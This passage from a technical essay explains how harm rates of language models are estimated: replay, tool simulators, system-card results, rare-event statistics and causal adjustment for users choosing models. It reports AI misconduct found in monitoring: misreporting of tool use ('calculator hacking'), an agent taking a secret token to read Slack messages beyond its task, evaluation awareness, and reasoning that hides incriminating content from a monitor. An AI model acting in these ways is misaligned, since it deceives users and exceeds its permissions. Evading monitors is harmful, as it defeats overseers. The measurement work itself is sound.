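| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which the naive forecast missed because it assumes rates stay the same. But replay did worse than the naive forecast on fabricated facts by as much as it did better on tools, because it predicted a large fall and the rate rose. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. This suggests that replay is most useful when rates change. However, the naive forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories, and a company does not know in advance which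 categories will change that much.

Replay did better against rate forecasts based on challenging prompts, which it outperformed in 6 of 9 categories ($p=0.047$). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they had to correct an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the result looked much stronger ($p=0.006$).

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate predicted from replay was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the behaviour had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, but it had become three times as common.

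Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was also the audit's one success. Auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the finding is little evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer behaviours.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product, or because the new model's users bring it different conversations. Write $r(B\to A)$ for the rate when model B answers prefixes from model A's traffic, $r(B\to B)$ for the rate when model B answers prefixes from its own traffic in the simulator, and $r(B)$ for the rate in real use. Then

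$$\frac{r(B\to A)}{r(B)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(B\to A)}{r(B\to B)}}_{\text{prefix error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(B\to B)}{r(B)}}_{\text{environment error}}.$$

With a perfect simulator and grader, $r(B\to A)$ would be the harmful-output rate under assignment and $r(B)$ would be the rate after release, so the prefix error measures the gap between the two. A company can calculate the prefix error only after release, when model B has its own traffic.

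For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues found that, with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when the errors are not small.

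The figure of 2.5 comes from one step between two similar models in the same product, a few months apart. The study included no large change in who uses the model or what it can do for them, so the figure is not good evidence that changes in usage hardly matter.

Suppose again that 1% of conversations come from ill-intentioned users. Model B gives a harmful answer in 1% of those conversations and in one in 100,000 of the others, so replay forecasts about 11 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. If the ill-intentioned share rises to 1.5% after the release, the real rate is about 16, and the prefix error is a factor of 1.45. If model B is so useful for wrongdoing that the share rises to 10%, the real rate is about 101, nine times the forecast. Replay gives 11 in both cases because it uses the old mix of users. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness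 to a step change in what models can do.

Smaller drifts in usage are easier to handle. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have worked better. Older conversations can still be of some use. WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

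### Simulating tools for agents

Replay is harder when the model is an agent, which acts through tools such as a command line or a web connection. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. The company also cannot let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because the model might cause the very harms the test is meant to detect, such as deleting or leaking data.

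OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, this tool simulator writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical command can get an identical result
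- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and the simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

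A judge's score near 50% does not guarantee accurate harm rates. If a misbehaviour occurs in one task in 1,000 and the simulator never reproduces the circumstances that trigger it, the forecast rate will be zero, but the judge's score will barely change. Replaying a model on its own traffic and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones is more informative. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, the simulated and real rates of misalignment were close.

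### Use in system cards

OpenAI has since used replay in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's chat traffic with both Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulated rates, $r(B\to A)$ and $r(A\to A)$. If the simulator distorts both rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of their ratio. The distortions may differ, though, and the failed forecast about sexual content in GPT-5.2 also came from comparing simulated rates.

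The comparison suggested about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers on mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, at a lenient threshold of 0.1 with no correction for testing many categories. The median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Sol did no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this result is hard to interpret because the forecast for GPT-5.4 had failed.

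The fifth step of the procedure was missing because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 card to compare that card's forecasts fairly with what happened. The newer card does report a partial check on agents. In replayed internal coding tasks, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI found an increase similar in size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company.

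OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to Sol's successor. GPT-6 Astra and Sol each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and a monitoring model rated any misalignment from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged tasks at that level, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Milder flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

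There were so few serious flags that, from chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming the two counts are independent. There are also two reasons to doubt that the monitor and the simulation worked the same way for both models.

First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Unexpected tool behaviour may contribute. According to a reply in the forum thread where Williams and colleagues presented their study, tool errors are one trigger in both real and simulated traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check cannot detect awareness that a model does not put into writing.

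The second concerns the monitor, which relies on the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have the same true rate. A detection gap that large seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because the system card also says that highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without the reasoning, but a smaller gap could explain part of it. OpenAI presents the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside users differ from its employees.

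### Harms too rare to appear in a replay

Suppose a company replays $n$ conversations and finds no harmful answers. The harm rate need not be zero. The largest rate $\theta$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce no cases 5% of the time:

$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If the grader finds no harmful answers among 200,000, the company can use the statistical rule of three to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5 per 100,000, provided that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of harmful answers, the limit doubles to 3 per 100,000. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

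Detecting an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in a sample, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour that common would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The threshold is almost seven times the rule-of-three bound for the same sample, and it depends on the untested assumption that the audit would notice ten occurrences.

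One remedy is to collect more data, but this soon becomes very expensive. Another is to oversample dangerous cases and correct for it, as in the earlier example, where reviewers read every flagged conversation and only 1% of the rest. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. OpenAI has also described a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Correcting for this selection also requires knowing each conversation's probability of being sampled.

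The gain in precision from oversampling risky conversations depends on how well the company can identify them. Suppose the harm rate is 1 per 100,000, and 90% of the harm occurs in the 1% of conversations that concern dangerous subjects. A uniform replay of 100,000 answers has a standard error of 1 per 100,000, as large as the rate itself. If half of the answers come from the dangerous 1% instead, the standard error falls to a little under 0.5 per 100,000. Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the few harmful answers on other subjects, which are now sampled about half as often.

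A company can also oversample dangerous answers to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. To make the copy, the researchers average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples, subtract the average over safe ones, and add the result to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. As in IPS, the estimate is a weighted average of the verdicts. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy.

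Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries. 500 ordinary samples then have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. If the unsafe copy answers harmfully half the time, 500 samples from it contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is close to the correct 0.0001.

These weights could collapse, as they did for long answers in logs. But here the researchers choose the model that generates the data, so they can limit how much the weights vary. They use the unsafe copy to generate only the first part of an answer and then switch to the original model, after which every token's ratio is 1. They can also blend the two models' probabilities at each step. If the original model makes up a share $\alpha$ of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$. In tests on five small open-weight models, the estimates matched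 those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In the same study, a language model reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised one model's chance of giving a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45. A few test questions therefore cannot replace a log of users' actual phrasings when estimating the harm rate for real traffic. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders lack. The study covered only single answers from models without a chain of thought.

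Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs instead. They estimated how often random text from a specified distribution would make a very small language model produce one particular token, using models that always choose the most probable next token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, with over four billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536. One group of methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and weighted them by how likely they were in the original distribution. Another recombined parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 observations into about four billion artificial ones. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the input search usually did best.

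Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, the input search often finds no triggering input and silently returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this but tends to overestimate. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so that a one-in-a-million chance might become six successive steps of one in ten. It was generally more accurate than recombination when over- and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, as they probably should for catastrophic harm. All of these experiments concern single tokens in tiny models. The input search also needs the exact probability of each input, which no company has for its users' messages.

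Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. For each request they measure $p$, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

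$$\log\frac1n\approx a\,\psi_n+b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. From 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across their tests of the riskiest single request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method fitting a curve to all the scores. To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword in most of the experiments. The unsafe-copy method could replace this shortcut.

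The forecast assumes that the small and large sets of requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues could guarantee this because a language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions. A company that extrapolates from its log can't guarantee it, because it fits the forecast to the ten most dangerous requests in model A's traffic, and model B may attract people who would never have appeared in that log.

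## When users choose which model they use

Many companies run several models at once and let users choose between them. An analyst can calculate a harm rate for each model from the usage logs. Comparing these rates is fair only if the models serve similar people with similar requests, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

Paying customers and free users choose differently. Under ChatGPT's old menu of models, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, compared with 7% of Plus subscribers, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). A log can record whether a user subscribes, but other differences between users are harder to see. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. Users had told the company that they preferred its conversational style and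 warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that critics had called one version of it almost sycophantic, and that users protested against its retirement partly because they found the newer model cold. If that month's log had shown more emotional reliance among GPT-4o users than among GPT-5.2 users, the cause could have been the model or the people who had stayed with it.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between companies. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot services, about 3% to 4% of conversations on Perplexity contained toxic language, compared with 11% to 13% on Grok. But across all five services, toxic language was more common in users' messages than in the chatbots' replies, so the difference may come more from the users than from the models.

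One way to separate which users a model attracts from how its replies affect them is to look only at opening messages, which users write before the model has done anything. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) does this for user harassment of 24 chat models. After the researchers removed duplicates, the harassment rate in opening messages was still about 15 times as high for the most abused model as for the least abused, though this figure is imprecise because very few opening messages to the least abused model were hostile. Models differed much less in how often users harassed them after they had replied. The researchers conclude that most of the variation comes from who each model attracts, with "uncensored" models and base models (which have had no training as assistants) drawing hostile and explicit users. The study measured harassment rather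 than requests for help with crimes, but people who want such help have at least as much reason to choose their model carefully.

### Raw rates that point the wrong way

Suppose the company with 1,000,000 conversations a month, 10,000 of them with ill-intentioned users, now offers both models. Model A produces harmful output in 0.01% of conversations with ordinary users and 4% of conversations with ill-intentioned users. Model B does so half as often with each group. Model B is also more capable, and ill-intentioned users choose it for 80% of their conversations, while ordinary users choose it for 20%.

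| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ordinary users | 792,000 | 198,000 |
| Conversations with ill-intentioned users | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected harmful outputs, ordinary users | 79.2 | 9.9 |
| Expected harmful outputs, ill-intentioned users | 80 | 160 |
| Raw rate in the log, per 100,000 | 20 | 82.5 |
| Rate under assignment, per 100,000 | 49.9 | 24.95 |

Model B's harm rate in the log is four times model A's because ill-intentioned users account for 3.9% of model B's conversations and 0.25% of model A's. For the same requests, model B's rate would be half of model A's. A company that trusted the raw rates might withdraw model B. If everybody then switched to model A and asked for the same things, the overall harm rate would rise from 33 to 50 per 100,000. Giving everybody model B would lower it to 25.

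Weighting can correct the comparison, but only with the right weights. To estimate model B's rate under assignment, the analyst divides each harmful output in its log by the probability that the user would choose model B, adds up the results and divides by the total number of conversations. Users choose model B in 20.6% of all conversations. If the analyst uses that figure throughout, every record gets the same weight and the estimate is

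$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\left(\frac{9.9+160}{0.206}\right)=82.5\text{ per }100{,}000,$$

which is just the raw rate again. With a separate probability for each type of user, the estimate is correct:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\left(\frac{9.9}{0.2}+\frac{160}{0.8}\right)=24.95\text{ per }100{,}000.$$

The company cannot calculate these probabilities directly because it does not know who is ill-intentioned. To estimate the rate of harmful output, however, it only needs to know how often people choose model B in each context, because a grader's verdict depends only on the text. If users send 70% of requests for phishing emails to model B, each harmful answer to such a request counts as $1/0.7$, whoever asked. The analyst must estimate these choice rates from the log, and in each kind of context, at least some people must choose model B.

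Replay doesn't need the weights, but the result depends on which conversations the company replays. If it runs model B only on model A's traffic, the estimate is 10 per 100,000, less than half the correct figure, because most ill-intentioned users have already left for model B. A company might easily make this mistake if it treats model A's log as its "normal" traffic. If it replays conversations from both models, the estimate is 24.95 per 100,000.

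Replay works only if intent shows in the context. In the example, model B gives harmful answers to 2% of ill-intentioned users because their requests differ from other users', and replay reproduces those requests, so no one has to identify the users. But if the difference came from an account setting missing from the log, the replayed model would run without that setting and its answers could differ from the real ones.

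In this example, model B halves the harm rate with both groups of users, so replaying both models on the same traffic shows a halving whichever model's traffic the company uses. The rates for models A and B are 20 and 10 per 100,000 on model A's traffic, and 165 and 82.5 on model B's. If model B were safer with ordinary users but more dangerous with ill-intentioned ones, either model could have the lower rate, depending on the mix of users.

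### The same answer in different hands

So far the outcome has been harmful output. When the outcome is caused harm, replaying all the traffic is no longer enough.

Suppose 7,000 people send exactly the same question, 6,000 to model A and 1,000 to model B, and both models give the same answer. One in ten ill-intentioned users does some damage with the answer, and nobody else does.

| | Model A | Model B | Total |
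|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Ill-intentioned users | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Cases of damage | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Rate | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |

A user would get the same answer from either model, so switching models would change nothing. If users were assigned a model instead of choosing one, the harm rate would be 1% for both. In the log, damage per user is eight times as high with model B.

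Replaying the question on either model produces the same answer, and a grader gives both the same verdict. The verdict is correct, since the outputs are equally harmful, but it doesn't measure how often people do damage with them. Importance weighting by token probabilities doesn't help either, because both models give the answer with the same probability. Every weight is therefore 1, and reweighting model A's log gives an estimate of 0.5% for model B. Nor does it help to split the records by context, because everyone sent the same question.

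The bias can arise without ill intent. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of programmers, whose familiarity with a project may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its code works in the end. An assistant popular with experienced programmers could then have a better record than an equally good one popular with beginners.

### Adding a randomized experiment

A company can remove self-selection by assigning models to users at random. Such experiments disrupt people's use of the product, so they tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore combine a large log in which users chose their own models, a small randomized experiment, and a simulator, which is their name for replay.

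In their causal graph, introduced earlier, the user's hidden state $U$ affects both the choice of model and the outcome, and the model affects the outcome only through its output. They add five assumptions:

- A1: In the experiment, chance decides which model answers, so the model is unrelated to $U$.
- A2: The simulator produces each output as often as the live model would, and produces nothing that participants in the experiment could not have received from that model.
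- A3: The log and the experiment measure the same outcome. For a given context, output and hidden state, its distribution is the same in the log, in the experiment and under assignment.
- A4: Once the context and the model are known, $U$ has no further connection with the output.
- A5: The contexts in the experiment come from the population for which the company wants the average.

Write $\pi_a(m\mid x)$ for the probability that model $a$ gives output $m$ in context $x$. The theorem states that the rate under assignment is

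$$\theta_a=\sum_x P(x)\sum_m \pi_a(m\mid x)\,q(x,m),$$

where $q(x,m)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,M=m]$ *in the experiment*. The simulator supplies $\pi_a$ and the experiment supplies $q$. The proof has four steps:

1. By A1, chance picked the model, and by A4 the output then depended only on the context, the model and the model's own randomness. The people who received output $m$ in context $x$ are therefore a fair sample of everyone who sent $x$.
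2. By A3, what happened to them is what would happen on average if everyone who sent $x$ received $m$.
3. By A2, replay shows how often model $a$ gives each output. Averaging $q(x,m)$ over those outputs gives the rate in context $x$.
4. By A5, averaging over the experiment's contexts gives the rate for the whole population.

In the example of the 7,000 users, random assignment would give each model about 10% ill-intentioned users, and both would show damage in about 1% of cases.

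For any model that took part in the experiment, the average outcome among the people assigned to it already equals $\theta_a$, with no replay. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem covers only these models, so their claim that identification requires both the experiment and the simulator seems too strict. The simple average is also more robust, because it remains correct if an account setting influences the answers, which violates A4, or if people act more readily on advice from a model whose name they trust, which adds an arrow from the model to the outcome.

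Replay matters more for a model that took no part in the experiment. Suppose a company has randomly assigned people to models A and B and wants to know about an unreleased model C. The same four steps apply if A or B could have given people in the experiment any answer that C gives. The experiment then shows what people do with each answer, and replay shows how often C would give it. This goes slightly beyond the published theorem, but it would be the most useful case for a company that wants an estimate before a release.

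### Six ways to use the log

The log plays no part in the theorem. It can still make the estimates more precise, because an experiment with a few hundred users gives only a rough idea of $q(x,m)$. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators. Each fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the context and the output, and they differ in what they take from the log. CVCI, short for cross-validated causal inference, is perhaps the easiest to describe. It chooses the regression $r$ that minimizes

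$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{exp}}(r)+\lambda\,L_{\text{log}}(r)+\text{penalty},$$

where $L_{\text{exp}}$ and $L_{\text{log}}$ are the average squared errors on the experiment and the log, and the penalty discourages extreme coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ the method ignores the log, and with $\lambda=1$ it ignores the experiment. The analyst chooses the value of $\lambda$ that best predicts experimental results held back from the fitting.

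The main test used 48 news articles and 20 systems for summarizing them, 16 of which were versions of two small Google models with different prompts. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. In the table, the average rank reflects how well each method chose the best system for an article, where 1 is the best possible. The last column gives the typical error in a system's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the log had 20,000 records and the experiment had between 100 and 800.

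| Estimator | What it takes from the log | What it takes from the experiment | Average rank | Error in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Nothing | The whole regression | 2.90 | 0.084 |
| OBS-Only | The whole regression | Nothing | 2.83 | 0.048 |
| Representation-EXP | A compact numerical description of the texts | A regression on that description | 5.62 | 0.020 |
| Grounded | A first prediction | A correction to the prediction | 3.21 | Not reported |
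| CVCI | Part of the data for one regression | The rest of the data, and the choice of $\lambda$ | 2.04 | 0.048 |
| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction, and part of the data for correcting it | The rest of the data for correcting it | 4.40 | Not reported |

No real user chose any of these systems. The articles, summaries and scores were real, but the researchers generated the "log" by drawing from the stored results according to a rule they had written. They invented four types of user, who gave different weights to the four qualities of a summary. For a user of type $\tau$, the rule picked system $a$ with probability

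$$P(a\mid x,\tau)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\eta_a(x)+\beta\,\xi_a(\tau)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta_{a'}(x)+\beta\,\xi_{a'}(\tau)}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{20}.$$

Here $\eta_a(x)$ measures how well the system suits the article, allowing for its cost, and $\xi_a(\tau)$ measures how much users of that type favour the system. At $\beta=0$ the user's type has no effect on the choice, so there is no confounding. The last term gives every system a small chance of being chosen. For the "experiment", the researchers sampled from the same results, choosing each system with equal probability.

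CVCI chose best on average, although its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. OBS-Only came second, slightly ahead of EXP-Only, even though it doesn't correct for confounding. In one version of the test, about 200 randomized records led to slightly better choices than 20,000 confounded ones, but 20 randomized records led to worse ones. The pattern was similar in a simulation with a known formula for the outcome. With 2,000 logged records and 100 randomized ones, OBS-Only did best at the three strongest levels of confounding, by less than 0.001 each time.

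A method can be good at choosing the best system and still estimate a harm rate badly. Choosing requires only the right order, and a bias that shifts all the scores by similar amounts can leave that order unchanged, but a harm rate has to be right in absolute terms. Representation-EXP was by far the worst at choosing systems, yet it had the smallest error in their average scores. Even that error, 0.02, is 80 times a harm rate of 25 per 100,000. The largest experiment in the comparison of average scores had 800 records, and the expected number of harmful outputs among them at that rate is 0.2.

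A second test used 500 real software problems and stored attempts by coding agents to fix them. The researchers varied how much the outcome depended on whether the fix worked and how much on features such as its size. When success had little weight, Representation-EXP made the best choices. As that weight increased, the methods that used logged outcomes overtook it, because the features it used to describe the texts contained little information about whether the code worked. Something similar could easily happen with harm. A description learned from users' ratings might capture tone and length well but omit the one wrong dose that makes an answer dangerous. Jin and Syrgkanis regard these results as specific to their benchmarks and recommend a live randomized test before any decision about deployment.

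### Front-door adjustment

Jin and Syrgkanis write of their randomization assumption that "without it, identification is impossible regardless of OBS size", which would mean that no log, however large, could determine the harm rate when users choose their own models. Their claim is right as a general statement about hidden confounders. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) likewise describes off-policy evaluation as generally impossible when unrecorded factors can influence decisions in arbitrary ways. But the graph that Jin and Syrgkanis use does not allow arbitrary influence, because the user's hidden state can affect which model answers but not what that model then writes.

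Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed how to use this kind of structure. His example was smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that an unrecorded gene causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine, so that a simple comparison of smokers and non-smokers is biased. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene has no effect on tar except through smoking, a researcher who measures the tar can still work out the effect of smoking. This is front-door adjustment, the method behind the earlier calculation about the sedative question, and it requires three conditions. With the model in place of smoking and the output in place of tar, they are:

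- The model affects the outcome only through the output.
- No back-door path connects the model to the output.
- The choice of model blocks every back-door path from the output to the outcome.

All three hold in the graph of Jin and Syrgkanis once the analyst also conditions on the context. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, give the formula for this case. In the notation used here it is

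$$\theta_a=\sum_x P(x)\sum_m \pi_a(m\mid x)\underbrace{\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,M=m,A=a']}_{\text{replaces } q(x,m)}.$$

The company can compute every term on the right from the log except $\pi_a$, which it can get from replay. The formula is the same as in the theorem, except that the inner sum, which weights each model's average outcome by its share of users, replaces the result of the experiment.

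It works because, by A4, the average outcome of an answer among one model's users reflects the whole mix of people who chose that model:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,m,a']=\sum_u P(u\mid x,a')\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,m,u].$$

Weighting by $P(a'\mid x)$ combines the separate groups into the full population that sent $x$, since $\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid x)\,P(u\mid x,a')=P(u\mid x)$. The result is the average outcome we would see if everyone who sent $x$ had received $m$.

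Among the 7,000 users, one seventh chose model B and six sevenths chose model A, so the inner sum is

$$\tfrac17\times4\%+\tfrac67\times0.5\%=1\%,$$

which is the correct rate, found without an experiment.

Pooling the two logs would also give 70 cases in 7,000, or 1%, but only because both models give this answer equally often. In the sedative example, model B gave the detailed answer more often, and pooling overstated the damage.

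In an appendix, Jin and Syrgkanis warn against conditioning on context and output alone. The appendix does not cover conditioning on the model as well, and the paper never discusses front-door adjustment. Under the paper's own assumptions, a log is sometimes enough, so "impossible" is too strong. The paper already assumes that A4 holds in the log as well as in the experiment, so the front-door formula does not require a weaker link between users and outputs. The formula gives the rate for the population in the log, which may differ from the one in the experiment.

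Front-door adjustment has had few convincing applications outside computing, because something unrecorded usually affects the intermediate step, as when polluted air puts tar in people's lungs. The method is more promising for automated systems, because a company can know exactly what determined the intermediate step. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions and applies it to data from a ride-hailing company, with the final discount on each ride as the intermediate step. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) provides estimators for the effect in each context, which a company could use to find the kinds of request on which one model does more harm than another.

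The method's first condition fails if people trust model B's name and act on its advice more readily, because the name then affects the outcome directly. Guo and colleagues explain that, under an extra assumption, the formula can still measure the part of the effect that passes through the intermediate step. For a chatbot, this would be the harm rate if everyone kept seeing the model name they had chosen while model B wrote the answers. A company that quietly replaces the model behind an existing name might want that figure.

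The method is harder to correct when A4 fails, as it does if a safeguard uses unlogged account signals. Long conversations are also a problem, because a user who means harm may rephrase a refused request until the model complies, so the outputs of the whole conversation depend on intent as well as on the model. Guo and colleagues note that the front-door assumptions cannot be tested with data on the context, model, output and outcome alone. They describe a test that needs an additional variable that is related to the choice of model but has no direct effect on the outcome. Model B's position in the menu might work if it varied between users for reasons unrelated to what they wanted.

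### Answers that only one model gives

The front-door formula requires the outcome of each answer among the users of every model. Guo and colleagues state this as a positivity condition: in every context, people must sometimes choose each model, and each model must sometimes give each answer. This corresponds to the overlap that reweighting requires, but it applies to both models even if the company only wants to know about one.

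Refusals often break it. Suppose that model A always refuses the question that the 7,000 people sent and that model B always answers it. The log shows damage in 4% of the 1,000 cases where people received the answer. It contains nothing about what model A's 6,000 users would have done with it, and the formula becomes

$$\tfrac17\times4\%+\tfrac67\times\text{(unknown)}.$$

Model B's rate under assignment is 1% if one in ten of the ill-intentioned people among them would have done damage, and 0.57% if none would have. The log is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can show which is true. In principle, the unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

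| Method | Estimate for model B if both models give the answer | Estimate for model B if only model B gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's own log | 4% | 4% |
| Model A's log, reweighted to stand for model B | 0.5% | 0% |
| Front-door adjustment | 1% | Anything from 0.6% to 86% |
| Random assignment of models | 1% | 1% |

This is consistent with Pearl's theorem. Pearl defines an effect as identifiable if researchers can compute it from any *positive* distribution that fits the graph, meaning one in which every combination of values has a nonzero probability. A log in which a model always refuses is not positive, because every combination in which the model complies has zero probability.

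Whether a longer log would help depends on why the answer is missing. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) distinguishes structural gaps, which no statistical procedure can fill, from random ones, which analysts may be able to fill by extrapolating. A safeguard that blocks every answer on a subject creates a structural gap. If model A answered one such question in 10,000, its 6,000 users would most likely still receive no answers, but the gap would be random, and a much longer log would contain enough answers to measure the outcome.

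Free text causes the same problem on a larger scale. Two models hardly ever write the same 500 words, so nearly every long answer in a log comes from only one of them. The cached benchmarks of Jin and Syrgkanis are an extreme case because they contain only one summary for each article and system. Unless two systems wrote identical text, the front-door formula has no second group of users to compare. Guo and colleagues describe a standard estimator that weights each record by the output's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. This is the importance weight again, and for long answers it leaves very little of the log usable. Their other estimators avoid calculating these probabilities but cannot supply outcomes for answers that a group of users never received.

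Grouping answers by meaning can help here too, but only if all the answers in a group have the same effect in a given context. Marginal weights require the same assumption, which is doubtful.

Random assignment avoids this difficulty because only model B has to answer. It sends model B a random share of the people who would otherwise have chosen model A, and the company can observe what they do. Jin and Syrgkanis are right that a log of users' own choices cannot identify the damage, whatever its size, for requests that one model always refuses. Two models' harm rates are also most likely to differ on these requests.

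## Which users and conversations are missing from the log

Every method so far uses only the conversations that reached the analyst. Some conversations are never logged, others are later removed, and the analyst may exclude more. If harm is more or less common in the missing conversations than in the rest, the harm rate in the log will differ from the rate for the whole product, even with perfect labels and no confounding.

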